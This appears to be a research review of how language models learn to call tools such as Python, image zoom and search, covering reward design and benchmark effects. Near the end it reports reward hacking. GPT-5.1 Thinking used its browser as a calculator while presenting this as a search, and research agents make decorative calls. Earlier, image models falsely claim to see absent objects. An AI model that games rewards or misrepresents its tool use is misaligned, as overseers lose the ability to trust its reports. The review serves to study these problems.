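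| Test | k = 1, with Python | k = 1, text | k = 256, with Python | k = 256, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

At k = 256, the AIME gaps amount to two and three problems out of 30. Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems, provides stronger evidence. The tool-using model solved about 79 of these problems (15.4%) that the text model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve.

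To see where the gain came from, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate these problems from 1 (needs abstract argument) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). The advantage was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points at k = 256 on those rated 2.5 or lower. They conclude that the interpreter helps with more than calculation.

But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Python from the effect of reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu label the text model in this test as plain Qwen3 8B, while the tool-using model had gone through their reinforcement learning. They also trained a text-only version, but they don't seem to have used it in the pass@k test. A trained model might do better on abstract problems because it has had more practice, with or without Python. In the ReTool experiments, text-only reinforcement learning produced about a third of the gain on AIME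 2024 that the full recipe with Python did. This problem may matter less at k = 256, if text-only training does lower pass@k there.

Giving a model a tool without extra training shows the effect of access alone. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), an unchanged 27-billion-parameter model scored 8.6% on image problems when it reasoned in text and 32.6% when it had a bare Python interpreter. It ran code in 99.9% of its attempts, an average of 3.5 times per attempt. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports gains even on language tasks. On one of these, Typos, models that could write code and had two examples in the prompt averaged 70.2%, compared with 52.3% for the same models in text and 57.8% for versions trained to reason at length.

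Access to a tool can also lower a model's accuracy if the model hasn't been trained to use it. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) found that Python lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 12.3% to 5.0%. After a warm start and GRPO, the model reached 33.8% with Python. A model like this one needs training for the tool to be useful at all, so it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the final score comes from the tool and how much from the training.

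### What models learn when they train with a tool

Ma and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without the enlarging tool separates the two more carefully. It also splits the gains and harms by whether the model called the tool. Let G be the accuracy with the tool available minus the accuracy without it. Each question that counts towards G falls into one of four groups. "Schema" refers to the tool description in the prompt, which can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool. The last column shows a made-up result for 100 questions, 60 of which the model gets right without the tool:

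| Without the tool | With the tool available | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Calls it, right | Call gain | +10 |
| Wrong | Doesn't call it, right | Schema gain | +2 |
| Right | Calls it, wrong | Call harm | −4 |
| Right | Doesn't call it, wrong | Schema harm | −3 |

Here G is +5 points. An evaluation that reported only this number would miss that the tool had corrected 10 answers and that its presence had spoiled 7. Each group's size is also a product of three probabilities. For the call gain, with F standing for the questions the model fails without the tool,

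$$\text{call gain} = P(F)\cdot P(\text{call} \mid F)\cdot P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}, F)$$

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.10 if the model calls the tool on 25 of the 40 questions it would otherwise fail. The three factors are the fraction of questions the model would fail without the tool, the fraction of those on which it calls the tool, and the fraction of those calls that lead to a correct answer.

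Training reduced a different kind of harm in each model. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, mainly stopped making mistakes that the tool description alone had caused. Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, mainly stopped making calls that turned right answers into wrong ones. The gains from tool calls stopped growing partly because P(F), the share of questions a model fails without the tool, fell. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy without the tool rose from 48.4% to 63.6% on average, so its P(F) dropped from about 52% to 36%. Even if it had kept calling the tool as often and as successfully on the questions it failed without it, its call gain would have fallen by almost 30%.

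The questions a model still can't solve without the tool are also harder than the ones it has learned to solve, which could hide progress in using the tool. To check, the researchers followed the questions each model had failed at the start of training. Calls on these became much more successful overall, but hardly improved on the questions the model still couldn't solve without the tool. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had learned to solve on its own.

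The researchers attribute 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL to the tool, but these shares don't show whether the tool's advantage, the gap G, grew or shrank. In Qwen3-VL it shrank, because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same tendency in three other open models that enlarge images. All three called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but access to it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. To test whether the models used the enlarged image, the researchers replaced the first enlargement with one that either contained the object in question or didn't. DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the pictures without it, while CodeV reported it as absent in 87.9% of the pictures that showed it clearly.

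They then repeated DeepEyes' training to see how this happened. The model's accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of claiming to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. The tool calls had stopped helping it answer. A model that can answer from the full image gets its reward whatever it says about the enlargement, so the answer reward can't correct false claims about it.

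If this explanation is right, different training questions should lead to different habits. Zhao and colleagues generated questions about small details and kept only those that the current model answered better when they gave it the right enlargement. They repeated the selection as the model improved, and also rewarded it for answering without calling the tool when it could. In 94.5% of cases, their 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether the object was present. It scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model they started from. They changed the questions and the reward together, so the selection may not explain all of the improvement.

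### Does unaided reasoning get weaker?

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian et al., 2025) warns that frequent tool calls may stunt a model's own reasoning, and borrows the term cognitive offloading for this. A model that uses a tool to search or compute at every step misses the practice of doing those steps itself. The paper also reports that the problem gets worse as models get larger. However, its main example is a search model that looks up things it could have answered alone, which is tool overuse and doesn't by itself show a loss of ability.

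In the image studies, models that trained with a tool showed no loss of ability when they had to work without it. Ma and colleagues' two models ended up level with models that had never had the tool, and Kim and colleagues' model finished 1.1 points ahead after it stopped using its tool.

The evidence from mathematics is less reassuring. Fang and Sun trained models with GRPO, some in the ordinary way and some with a reward that discourages calls on easy problems. With Python switched off, the models trained to call less scored up to 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024, which the researchers take as a sign that these models had learned to do more of the reasoning themselves. But both groups trained with Python, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary training made models worse at reasoning without it. Part of the gap may also come from habit, because a model used to calling Python may waste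 text on calls that are rejected. A better test would train one copy of a model with Python and another in text alone, then test both without Python. None of these mathematics studies reports such a test.

Offloading has a clearer effect on how models justify their answers. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, with and without a code interpreter. They used 1,000 competition problems on which code helps but isn't enough. Newer systems have since replaced these models, but they were much larger than most of the open models in this field. Among correct solutions, the researchers measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing and had GPT-5 compare the reasoning:

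| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Missing steps | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Solution GPT-5 preferred | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Steps that a grading model judged sound | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With code, the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions. They tended to test many cases and treat the pattern they found as proved, much as Lin and Xu's model settled on √3. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia.

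The average differences are small, and GPT-5 preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with code. The gap generally widened as the number of calls grew, but harder questions probably prompt more calls and are also harder to justify fully. The researchers confirmed the problem by hand in 54.3% of 70 solutions, but they had chosen the 70 that scored worst on their measures, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is.

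When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as helpful hints, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions to the ordinary tool-using ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference to 58.2%, with accuracy slightly above the original at 27.6%. Training therefore seems able to improve the weaker justifications, at least partly.

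### Good habits, and when to believe the output

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha et al., 2026) compared how well three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters used code to solve symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failed approach for a new one in 44% of responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two models.

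A strong model might show these habits without owing its success to them. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the warm-start transcripts from the ReTool recipe so that they displayed the habits, and then trained models on the old and new versions. These are the average scores on three mathematics tests after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Original transcripts | Transcripts with added habits |
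|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The rewritten transcripts helped the two models that lacked the habits and hurt Qwen3-8B, which already had them. Qwen3-8B's answers became much shorter after a warm start on either version of the transcripts, and with the rewritten version it also used fewer words such as "wait" and "check" that accompany its usual self-correction. As in other warm starts, the model took on the style of its examples, which here was worse than its own. The added habits did help the base version of Qwen3-8B, which hasn't had the later training in reasoning.

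Checking a result with code is useful only if the model acts on the program's output, and models often don't. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to audit more than 32,000 transcripts from open models that solve mathematics problems with Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In at least 15% of the wrong answers, the program's output was correct and the model ignored it. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program returned the correct value, 17, but the model had worked out 18 without code and gave that as its answer.

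These models gave too little weight to their tool's output, whereas Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' models gave it too much. The difference may depend on when the model calls the tool. A model that has already reached an answer in text tends to keep it when the output disagrees, while a model that starts with code has no earlier answer to compare with the output.

Xu and colleagues' remedy doesn't require any training. It estimates how confident the model was while writing a program, by taking the geometric mean of the highest probability at each token of the code:

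$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

A few very uncertain tokens are enough to lower C noticeably. The software then adds a sentence telling the model to accept the output and answer if C is above a threshold, or to reconsider its reasoning and code if C is below it. Across eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model gained the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. The researchers set the threshold by experiment and report how the average on the same five tests varies with it, so some of the gain may come from fitting the threshold to the tests. But the method also raised the scores of three 7-billion-parameter models on a separate exam, AIME 2025, by 4.4 to 6.7 points, or one to two problems out of 30.

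## How a reward for calling tools competes with the reward for correct answers

When a model calls its tool too rarely, developers can add a bonus for tool calls to the reward for correct answers. They can give the bonus to every rollout with a call or only to those that also reach the correct answer. The bonus changes which rollouts score above average, so training can reinforce calls that make the answers worse. How much accuracy drops depends on the form of the bonus and, under GRPO, on the other rollouts in the group.

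### Where calling starts to pay

With a reward for the answer alone, training encourages calls on a question when p_tool exceeds p_text, that is, when rollouts with a call succeed more often than rollouts in text. Suppose every rollout with a call earns a bonus b, whether its answer is right or wrong. Calling then pays if

$$p_{\text{tool}} + b > p_{\text{text}}$$

If the model solves a question in text half the time and b is 0.2, calling pays as soon as it succeeds more than 30% of the time. A stricter bonus pays only for correct answers, so that a correct rollout earns 1 + λ with a call and 1 without:

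$$(1+\lambda)\,p_{\text{tool}} > p_{\text{text}}$$

With λ = 0.2, calls have to succeed about 42% of the time. A curiosity bonus shrinks as the tool-use rate q nears a target h and disappears once the rate gets there. In a simple version, calling pays if

$$p_{\text{tool}} + c\,\max(0,\,h-q) > p_{\text{text}}$$

With c = 0.5 and h = 0.5, the bonus is 0.2 at a tool-use rate of 10% and 0.1 at a rate of 30%, which puts the break-even point at 0.3 and 0.4. From a rate of 50% on, it is back at 0.5. The table gives the success rate that calls need on hard, medium and easy questions:

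| Reward for calling | p_text = 0.1 | p_text = 0.5 | p_text = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2, always | none, calling always pays | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, only if the answer is correct | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Curiosity bonus at a tool-use rate of 30% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A bonus for every tool call can discourage careful reasoning on hard questions. If the model solves a question in text 10% of the time, careful reasoning earns an average reward of 0.1, while a useless call followed by a wrong answer earns a bonus of 0.2. Giving the bonus only when the answer is correct avoids this problem, but it gives little encouragement to a model whose calls mostly fail. If the model is correct 30% of the time with the tool and 50% without it, the bonus λ must exceed 0.67 before training encourages calls, compared with 0.2 for an unconditional bonus.

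In that example, a bonus large enough to encourage tool calls can also lower accuracy. A model that calls its tool in 27% of rollouts answers 44.6% of such questions correctly. If an unconditional bonus of 0.3 raised the tool-use rate to 100% and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to 30%. Developers who add a bonus hope that practice will raise the model's accuracy with the tool (p_tool) above its accuracy without it (p_text).

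A fixed bonus also keeps pushing after it has done its job. Once calls and text succeed equally often, the answer reward no longer favors either, but the bonus still raises the tool-use rate towards 100%, which is where Kim and colleagues' bonus took it. The curiosity bonus stops earlier. As long as calls do worse than text, the rate settles where the bonus exactly makes up for the difference:

$$q^* = h - \frac{p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{tool}}}{c}$$

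With the same numbers, the rate settles at 30% when p_tool = 0.4 and at 10% when p_tool = 0.3. The model keeps practicing tool calls a little and loses some accuracy as a result.

### What standardizing does to a small bonus

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can be very small, so a tenth of a point can have a larger effect in one group than in another. These break-even points assume the effect is the same in every group.

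Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1.0, and four of them also earn a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the four rollouts with the bonus get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages in an evenly split group, so training makes half of the correct rollouts less likely, as if they were wrong. Without the bonus, the group would have had no effect. Reducing the bonus to 0.001 wouldn't help, because the advantages would still be practically +1 and −1. If seven of the eight rollouts earn the bonus, the remaining correct one gets −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of eight.

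The same 0.1 hardly matters in a group with mixed results:

| Group of eight | Rollouts with the bonus | Correct, no bonus | Wrong, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, four with the bonus | +1 | −1 | none in the group |
| Four correct, two of them with the bonus | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |
| All wrong, four with the bonus | +1 | none in the group | −1 |

The bonus separates two correct rollouts by 0.19 in the mixed group and by 2 in the all-correct group. A tool-call bonus given only for correct answers therefore has the strongest effect on questions that the model already solves every time, where a tool helps least. An unconditional bonus also has a strong effect when every answer is wrong, and it then reinforces any call, even a pointless one.

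Lin and Xu ran into this problem when they tried to make Qwen3-8B call Python earlier in its solutions. At first they changed the reward. Every correct rollout with code earned

$$R_i = 1 + \delta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{t_i - \mathrm{mean}(t)}{\mathrm{std}(t)},\,-c,\,c\Big)$$

where t is the position of the first call, counted in tokens, and the negative number δ turns an early call into a gain and a late one into a loss. In an all-correct group, the 1 drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the order of the calls alone decides the advantages. Since advantages in a group add up to zero, about half of the correct rollouts get a negative one.

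This reward standardizes twice, first the positions and then the rewards, so it magnifies even trivial differences. If four correct rollouts first call Python at token 2,000 and four at token 6,000, the advantages are +1 and −1. If the calls come at tokens 3,990 and 4,010, the advantages are the same, even though the gap is only 20 tokens instead of 4,000.

A correct answer can also score below the group's mean reward when some answers in the group are wrong. If all the correct rollouts contain code, their extra terms roughly cancel, so the mean stays near p, the share of correct answers. A correct rollout then falls below the mean if the penalty for its late call exceeds 1 − p. That threshold is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.125 when seven are.

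Training with this reward soon became unstable, and the model's reward collapsed. Lin and Xu blame the standardization. The arithmetic is consistent with that, but they didn't test the same reward without standardization, which makes this a likely but unproven cause. They also trained with DAPO, which in its original form discards groups whose answers are all correct. Since they describe such groups as common, they presumably removed that filter or applied it to total rewards, which differ within a group because of the extra term.

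### Changing the advantage instead of the reward

Their fix, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It computes the advantage from correctness, as usual, and then adds a limited term for the timing of the call:

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta\,\frac{t_i - \mathrm{mean}(t)}{\mathrm{mean}(L)},\,-k\,A_{\text{correct},i},\;k\,A_{\text{correct},i}\Big)$$

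L is the length of a rollout, and both means cover only the correct rollouts that contain code. Suppose such rollouts have an advantage of 0.5, are 8,000 tokens long on average and make their first call at token 4,000 on average. With δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the term can't exceed 0.35 in either direction:

| First call at token | Term before the limit | Term after the limit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
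| 2,000 | +0.50 | +0.35 | 0.85 |
| 3,500 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

Because k is below 1, a correct answer always has a positive advantage, however late the model calls the tool. Dividing by the average length also keeps small differences in the timing of the call from changing the advantage much. A call at token 3,990 raises it by 0.0025, and a call at token 4,010 lowers it by the same amount.

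When the whole group is correct, A_correct is zero, so the limit is zero and the timing term disappears. The term also disappears when only one correct rollout contains code, because the timing of its call is then the average. ASPO therefore trains timing only on questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. This avoids the earlier failure, but the model learns nothing from the timing term about when to call a tool on easy questions.

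The formula rewards only early tool calls. A correct rollout that uses text alone still gets 0.5, less than a rollout with an early call and more than one with a late call. Even so, the model came to use Python in nearly all of its attempts.

Lin and Xu trained one version with these settings and a more aggressive one with δ = −2.5 and k = 0.9. In both runs, the training curve was nearly identical to the one for the answer reward alone, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was statistically the same.

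### When a large tool reward helps

One experiment seems to contradict this caution. *AdaReasoner* gives the tool reward up to twice the weight of the answer reward, and the score on a task called VSP rises by more than 20 points. Each VSP question shows a map of a frozen lake with a start, a goal and holes in the ice. The model must find a safe path in navigation questions, and judge whether a given path or location is safe in verification questions.

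The total reward is a weighted sum of a tool score and an answer score, each between 0 and 4, but it is zero if any step is badly formatted. Each tool call earns one point for a valid wrapper, one for naming an existing tool, and up to one point each for the share of parameter names and the share of parameter values that are correct. The tool score is the average over all calls in the rollout, so five good calls earn no more than one good call, and a sloppy extra call lowers the score.

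The researchers trained a model for 100 steps at each of four settings and checked that the training curves had leveled off:

| Weight of tool score to answer score | Navigation | Verification | Both | Both, on map sizes not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 51.83% | 95.00% | 71.45% | 57.37% |
| 1:2 | 49.50% | 95.80% | 70.55% | 63.11% |
| 1:1 | 64.00% | 96.40% | 78.73% | 70.54% |
| 2:1 | 90.33% | 96.80% | 93.27% | 82.34% |

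The paper says that performance improves consistently with the tool weight, but raising it from 0:1 to 1:2 slightly lowered the score on the standard test. Almost all of the later gain comes from navigation. Verification was already at 95% with no tool reward, although on new map sizes that first increase raised it from 75.58% to 94.29%.

These bonuses are very large by the break-even formula. If a rollout without calls gets no tool score, then at a weight of 2:1 a wrong answer after flawless calls earns 8 points, while a right answer without a call earns 4. The model would therefore never gain by skipping the tools, however often it answers correctly in text. One might expect it to make well-formed calls and neglect the answer.

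The tool reward and the answer reward hardly competed, probably because good tool calls nearly determine the answer on this task. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model found the starting point on the map only 47% of the time, while a pointing tool finds it every time. Another tool draws a path on the map so the model can see whether it crosses a hole, and a third, A\*, computes the shortest safe path from the coordinates. Text-only training with GRPO raised the model's VSP score only from 28.09% to 30.18%, so p_text had little chance of overtaking p_tool. The reward also checked whether the calls and their parameters were correct. With these tools and this reward, a rollout that earns a high tool score usually earns the answer reward as well.

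Kim and colleagues' bonus added only 0.7 points, under the opposite conditions. Their model already answered more than half of the spatial questions correctly, the tool was poorly suited to those questions, and the reward did not depend on whether an enlargement was sensible.

The available tools may also explain part of the AdaReasoner result. In a separate experiment, the model scored 44.83% on navigation when trained without A\* and 96.33% when trained with it. AdaReasoner does not report whether A\* was available in the weight experiment. If it was, the larger tool reward may have mattered mainly because it got the model to try A\* within 100 steps. In the run with A\*, the model also learned to stop calling A\* on verification questions, where it is useless. The averaging may have made this easier, since dropping a call does not lower the tool reward if the remaining calls are good.

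The main text of *AdaReasoner* also describes a different reward from the one in its appendix. There, a correct answer earns full reward with or without tools, and good calls earn partial credit only when the answer is wrong. If this credit is s, calling pays when

$$p_{\text{tool}} + (1-p_{\text{tool}})\,s > p_{\text{text}}$$

With p_text = 0.5 and s = 0.3, calls have to succeed about 29% of the time. Such a reward has an advantage under GRPO. When every answer in a group is correct, all rewards are equal, so correct answers that skipped the tool aren't penalized. When every answer is wrong, the rollouts with better calls still get higher rewards. It's unclear which of the two rewards was used for the results in the table.

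### Paying for each call

Like the answer reward, a tool bonus goes to the whole rollout, so it can't distinguish a useful call from a useless one. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it gradient conflict when training discourages a good call because the final answer is wrong. In their example, a model asked to name a nobleman's grandfather sensibly searches for the father first, but then gives the father as the answer.

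Their remedy is a second model that grades each call. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve questions with a search engine and then judge whether each of its searches was necessary and whether the query was good. A call scores 1 if it meets both criteria and 0 otherwise. In a check of 100 transcripts, people agreed with 89% of the labels on each criterion. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labeled transcripts to predict the score.

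They then put these scores into the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5 models. Every token receives the standardized answer reward plus a small share α of the standardized scores of the calls that end at or after it:

$$A_j = \hat r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \sum_{m \ge j} \gamma^{\,m-j}\,\hat s_m$$

Here m is the position where a call ends, and the discount γ makes distant calls count for less. The method standardizes the scores separately for each round, so it compares third calls only with other third calls. The researchers had tried standardizing the scores of all calls in a group together. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so this version penalized long rollouts and the model learned to make fewer calls. It averaged 2.36 searches per question and scored 41.2%, compared with 2.72 searches and 42.5% when each round was standardized separately.

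The best values of α turned out to be tiny. This table gives the average score of the 3-billion-parameter model on seven sets of factual questions:

| Weight α of the call scores | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer reward only) | 32.75% | 42.33% |
| 0.01 | 32.17% | 43.49% |
| 0.05 | 34.93% | 43.28% |
| 0.1 | 34.14% | 42.40% |
| 0.3 | 30.56% | |

The pattern is the reverse of AdaReasoner's. A call reward with three tenths of the answer reward's weight already did harm. In search, a well-formed, relevant query often returns nothing decisive, so a good call score is a much weaker sign of a correct final answer than it is on the frozen lake. The researchers chose the two best weights using the same test sets, so those gains are somewhat overstated. With the weights fixed, though, the method also raised average scores by 1.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the search questions (with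 GRPO), and by 2.2 and 1.5 points for two mathematics models that write code.

These gains probably don't come from resolving the conflict. With α = 0.01, five rollouts per group and at most five searches each, the call scores can change an advantage by at most about 0.1. A wrong answer in a mixed group has an advantage of −0.5 or lower, so a good search in that rollout still gets a negative advantage, only slightly closer to zero. The scores can determine the direction of the update only when all five answers are right or all five are wrong, where plain GRPO learns nothing. The method may therefore help mostly by distinguishing between rollouts in those groups.

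In the PPO runs, the two halves of the grade worked better together than either did alone. With a reward for query quality only, the model made 3.96 searches per question and scored 31.07%, less than with the answer reward alone. Rewarding query quality works much like an unconditional bonus, because another well-phrased search always earns something. With a reward for necessity only, the model made 2.82 searches and scored 32.29%. With both, it made 2.75 searches and scored 34.93%.

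### Paying for the right kind of tool

Running a second model over every call adds about 9% to the training time. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTIR*, use a simple rule instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on a mixture of tasks, gave it both a search engine and a Python interpreter, and set the reward to

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{act}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{out}}$$

The reward has an output part, r_out, which scores the answer, and an action part, r_act. The action part is 1 when the model uses Python on a mathematics problem or search on a factual question that needs several steps. It is −1 when the model uses search on the mathematics problem or Python on the factual question, even if the answer is right. On general instructions, r_act is always 1, so the model can learn for itself whether a tool helps.

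The action part of the reward is a small bonus that doesn't depend on the answer. If a rollout without any call gets 0 for its action, calling the right tool increases the expected reward as long as p_tool is above p_text − 0.11, which is 0.39 in the standard example. Calling the wrong tool increases it only if p_tool is above 0.61.

Standardization should magnify these tenths of a point too, yet Wei and colleagues report that both parts of the reward rose steadily during training. Their tool-choice reward may behave differently from the early-code reward because it can become constant. Once every rollout in a group picks the right tool, they all earn the same 0.1 and GRPO subtracts it. First calls almost never come at exactly the same token, so a reward for timing keeps ranking some correct answers above others.

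Some versions of the training left out or changed one ingredient:

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA (factual) | MATH500 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.47% | 62.6% | 51.02% |
| No penalty for the wrong tool | 42.64% | 58.2% | 47.13% |
| Required code for some instructions | 43.12% | 57.2% | 44.36% |
| No instruction-following tasks in training | 44.67% | 63.4% | 13.12% |

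In the version with required code, the researchers made the model use tools on four types of instruction where a program ought to help, such as using a keyword a certain number of times. Performance fell on all three tests. The researchers' choice of when to use a tool worked less well than what the model learned from the output reward. None of the versions removes the positive part of the action reward, so the experiments support the penalty but don't show whether the 0.1 reward for calling a tool had any effect.

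### Partial credit for a call

All these methods still reward the final answer. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) removed that reward. It trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 4,000 single steps taken from longer tasks, each with a known correct call, and rewarded the models only for matching that call. This leaves no answer reward to compete with the reward for calling tools, but someone has to supply the correct calls.

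The reward gives partial credit. A call earns points for the tool's name, the parameter names and each correct value. The total is scaled to lie between −3 and 3, and correct formatting adds one more point. Suppose the correct call asks a weather tool about a city and a date. The maximum is 4 points, with 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values. If the model gets only the date's value wrong, it earns 3 points, which scales to 6 · 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. Because a nearly correct call scores higher than a mostly wrong one, the model still learns something from a group with no perfect call.

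In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in this scoring. A call to the wrong tool with the right city and date also gets 3 of 4 points, as many as the call with the wrong date, even though the arguments are useless if the tool is wrong. Their own reward gives nothing for a call to the wrong tool. The right tool earns 0.4, exactly the right parameter names add 0.3, and the right values add another 0.3.

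They compared the two rewards, and a plain reward for a perfect match, on the same training data with a 7-billion-parameter model. The tests were API-Bank and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which mostly check whether a model makes the right calls:

| Reward | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match or nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% |
| Partial credit, added up | 64.32% | 57.73% |
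| Partial credit, gated | 66.67% | 59.62% |

Giving some form of partial credit raised scores by about four points over all-or-nothing credit, and the gated reward added about two more. The gated reward differs in other ways, such as giving no credit for some correct parameter names if others are missing, so the two points may not all come from the gate. The full method in *MATCH* also chooses training examples by difficulty, which raised the scores further, to 72.19% and 62.87%.

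Qian and colleagues also tested adding up to one point for longer reasoning before a call, on top of the reward for the call itself. The reasoning generally got longer, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its success at recognizing that none of the available tools fitted the request fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. The overall score fell by four percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose by one for a Llama model of the same size.

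A reward for matching known calls could produce models that are good only at matching calls. To test whether their answers also improved, the researchers gave the models a search engine and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They scored only the final answer, and the models hadn't trained on such questions. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 72.0%, a gain of three questions out of 125, while its searches rose from 1.42 to 1.63 per question.

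## Models that call tools for the reward, and models that stop calling them

Rewarding a model for calling tools teaches it to make pointless calls along with useful ones, because it still gets the reward when further calls no longer improve the answer. Penalizing calls discourages the pointless ones, but the surest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to stop calling tools altogether.

### Searches that were really sums

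Pointless calls have appeared in a commercial system much larger than most models in this field. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. Some part of its training presumably rewarded browser calls whether or not they looked anything up, as a check that only detects browser calls would do.

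Calculator hacking was rare per response, but in OpenAI's comparison of three releases, its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behavior. That rate was probably at least 322 per 100,000 responses, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true. Calculator hacking was much rarer in the later models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. These rates count all responses, including the many that presumably needed no browser, so the share of browser calls affected must be higher.

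To catch such habits before release, Williams and colleagues had the new model rewrite the last response in past conversations, then searched the new responses for problems. They conclude that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate and the largest error among the 20 behaviors they tracked. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live service. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test for GPT-5.1 with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use. Those conversations are older than GPT-5.1, so the habit seems to come from the model itself rather than from copying earlier turns.

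OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors first reported for GPT-5.1. The name suggests that using the calculator also let the model avoid citing sources.

### How many calls a model could drop

Models also make unnecessary calls when no reward encourages them. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 221 attempts by two open models, Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, at questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on long tasks requiring web searches, files and code. A language model then marked the calls that each attempt could have dropped or merged with a neighboring call. It marked at least one call in 82.8% of attempts, with similar rates for both model sizes, and about two thirds of all calls. Ye and colleagues also cite *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of "tool-call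 hacking" in research agents, as evidence that models make decorative calls.

The unnecessary calls fall into three kinds, and an attempt can contain more than one:

| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 wasteful attempts | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| The call returns nothing new and relevant | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| The call repeats an earlier one | 63.4% | 68.1% |
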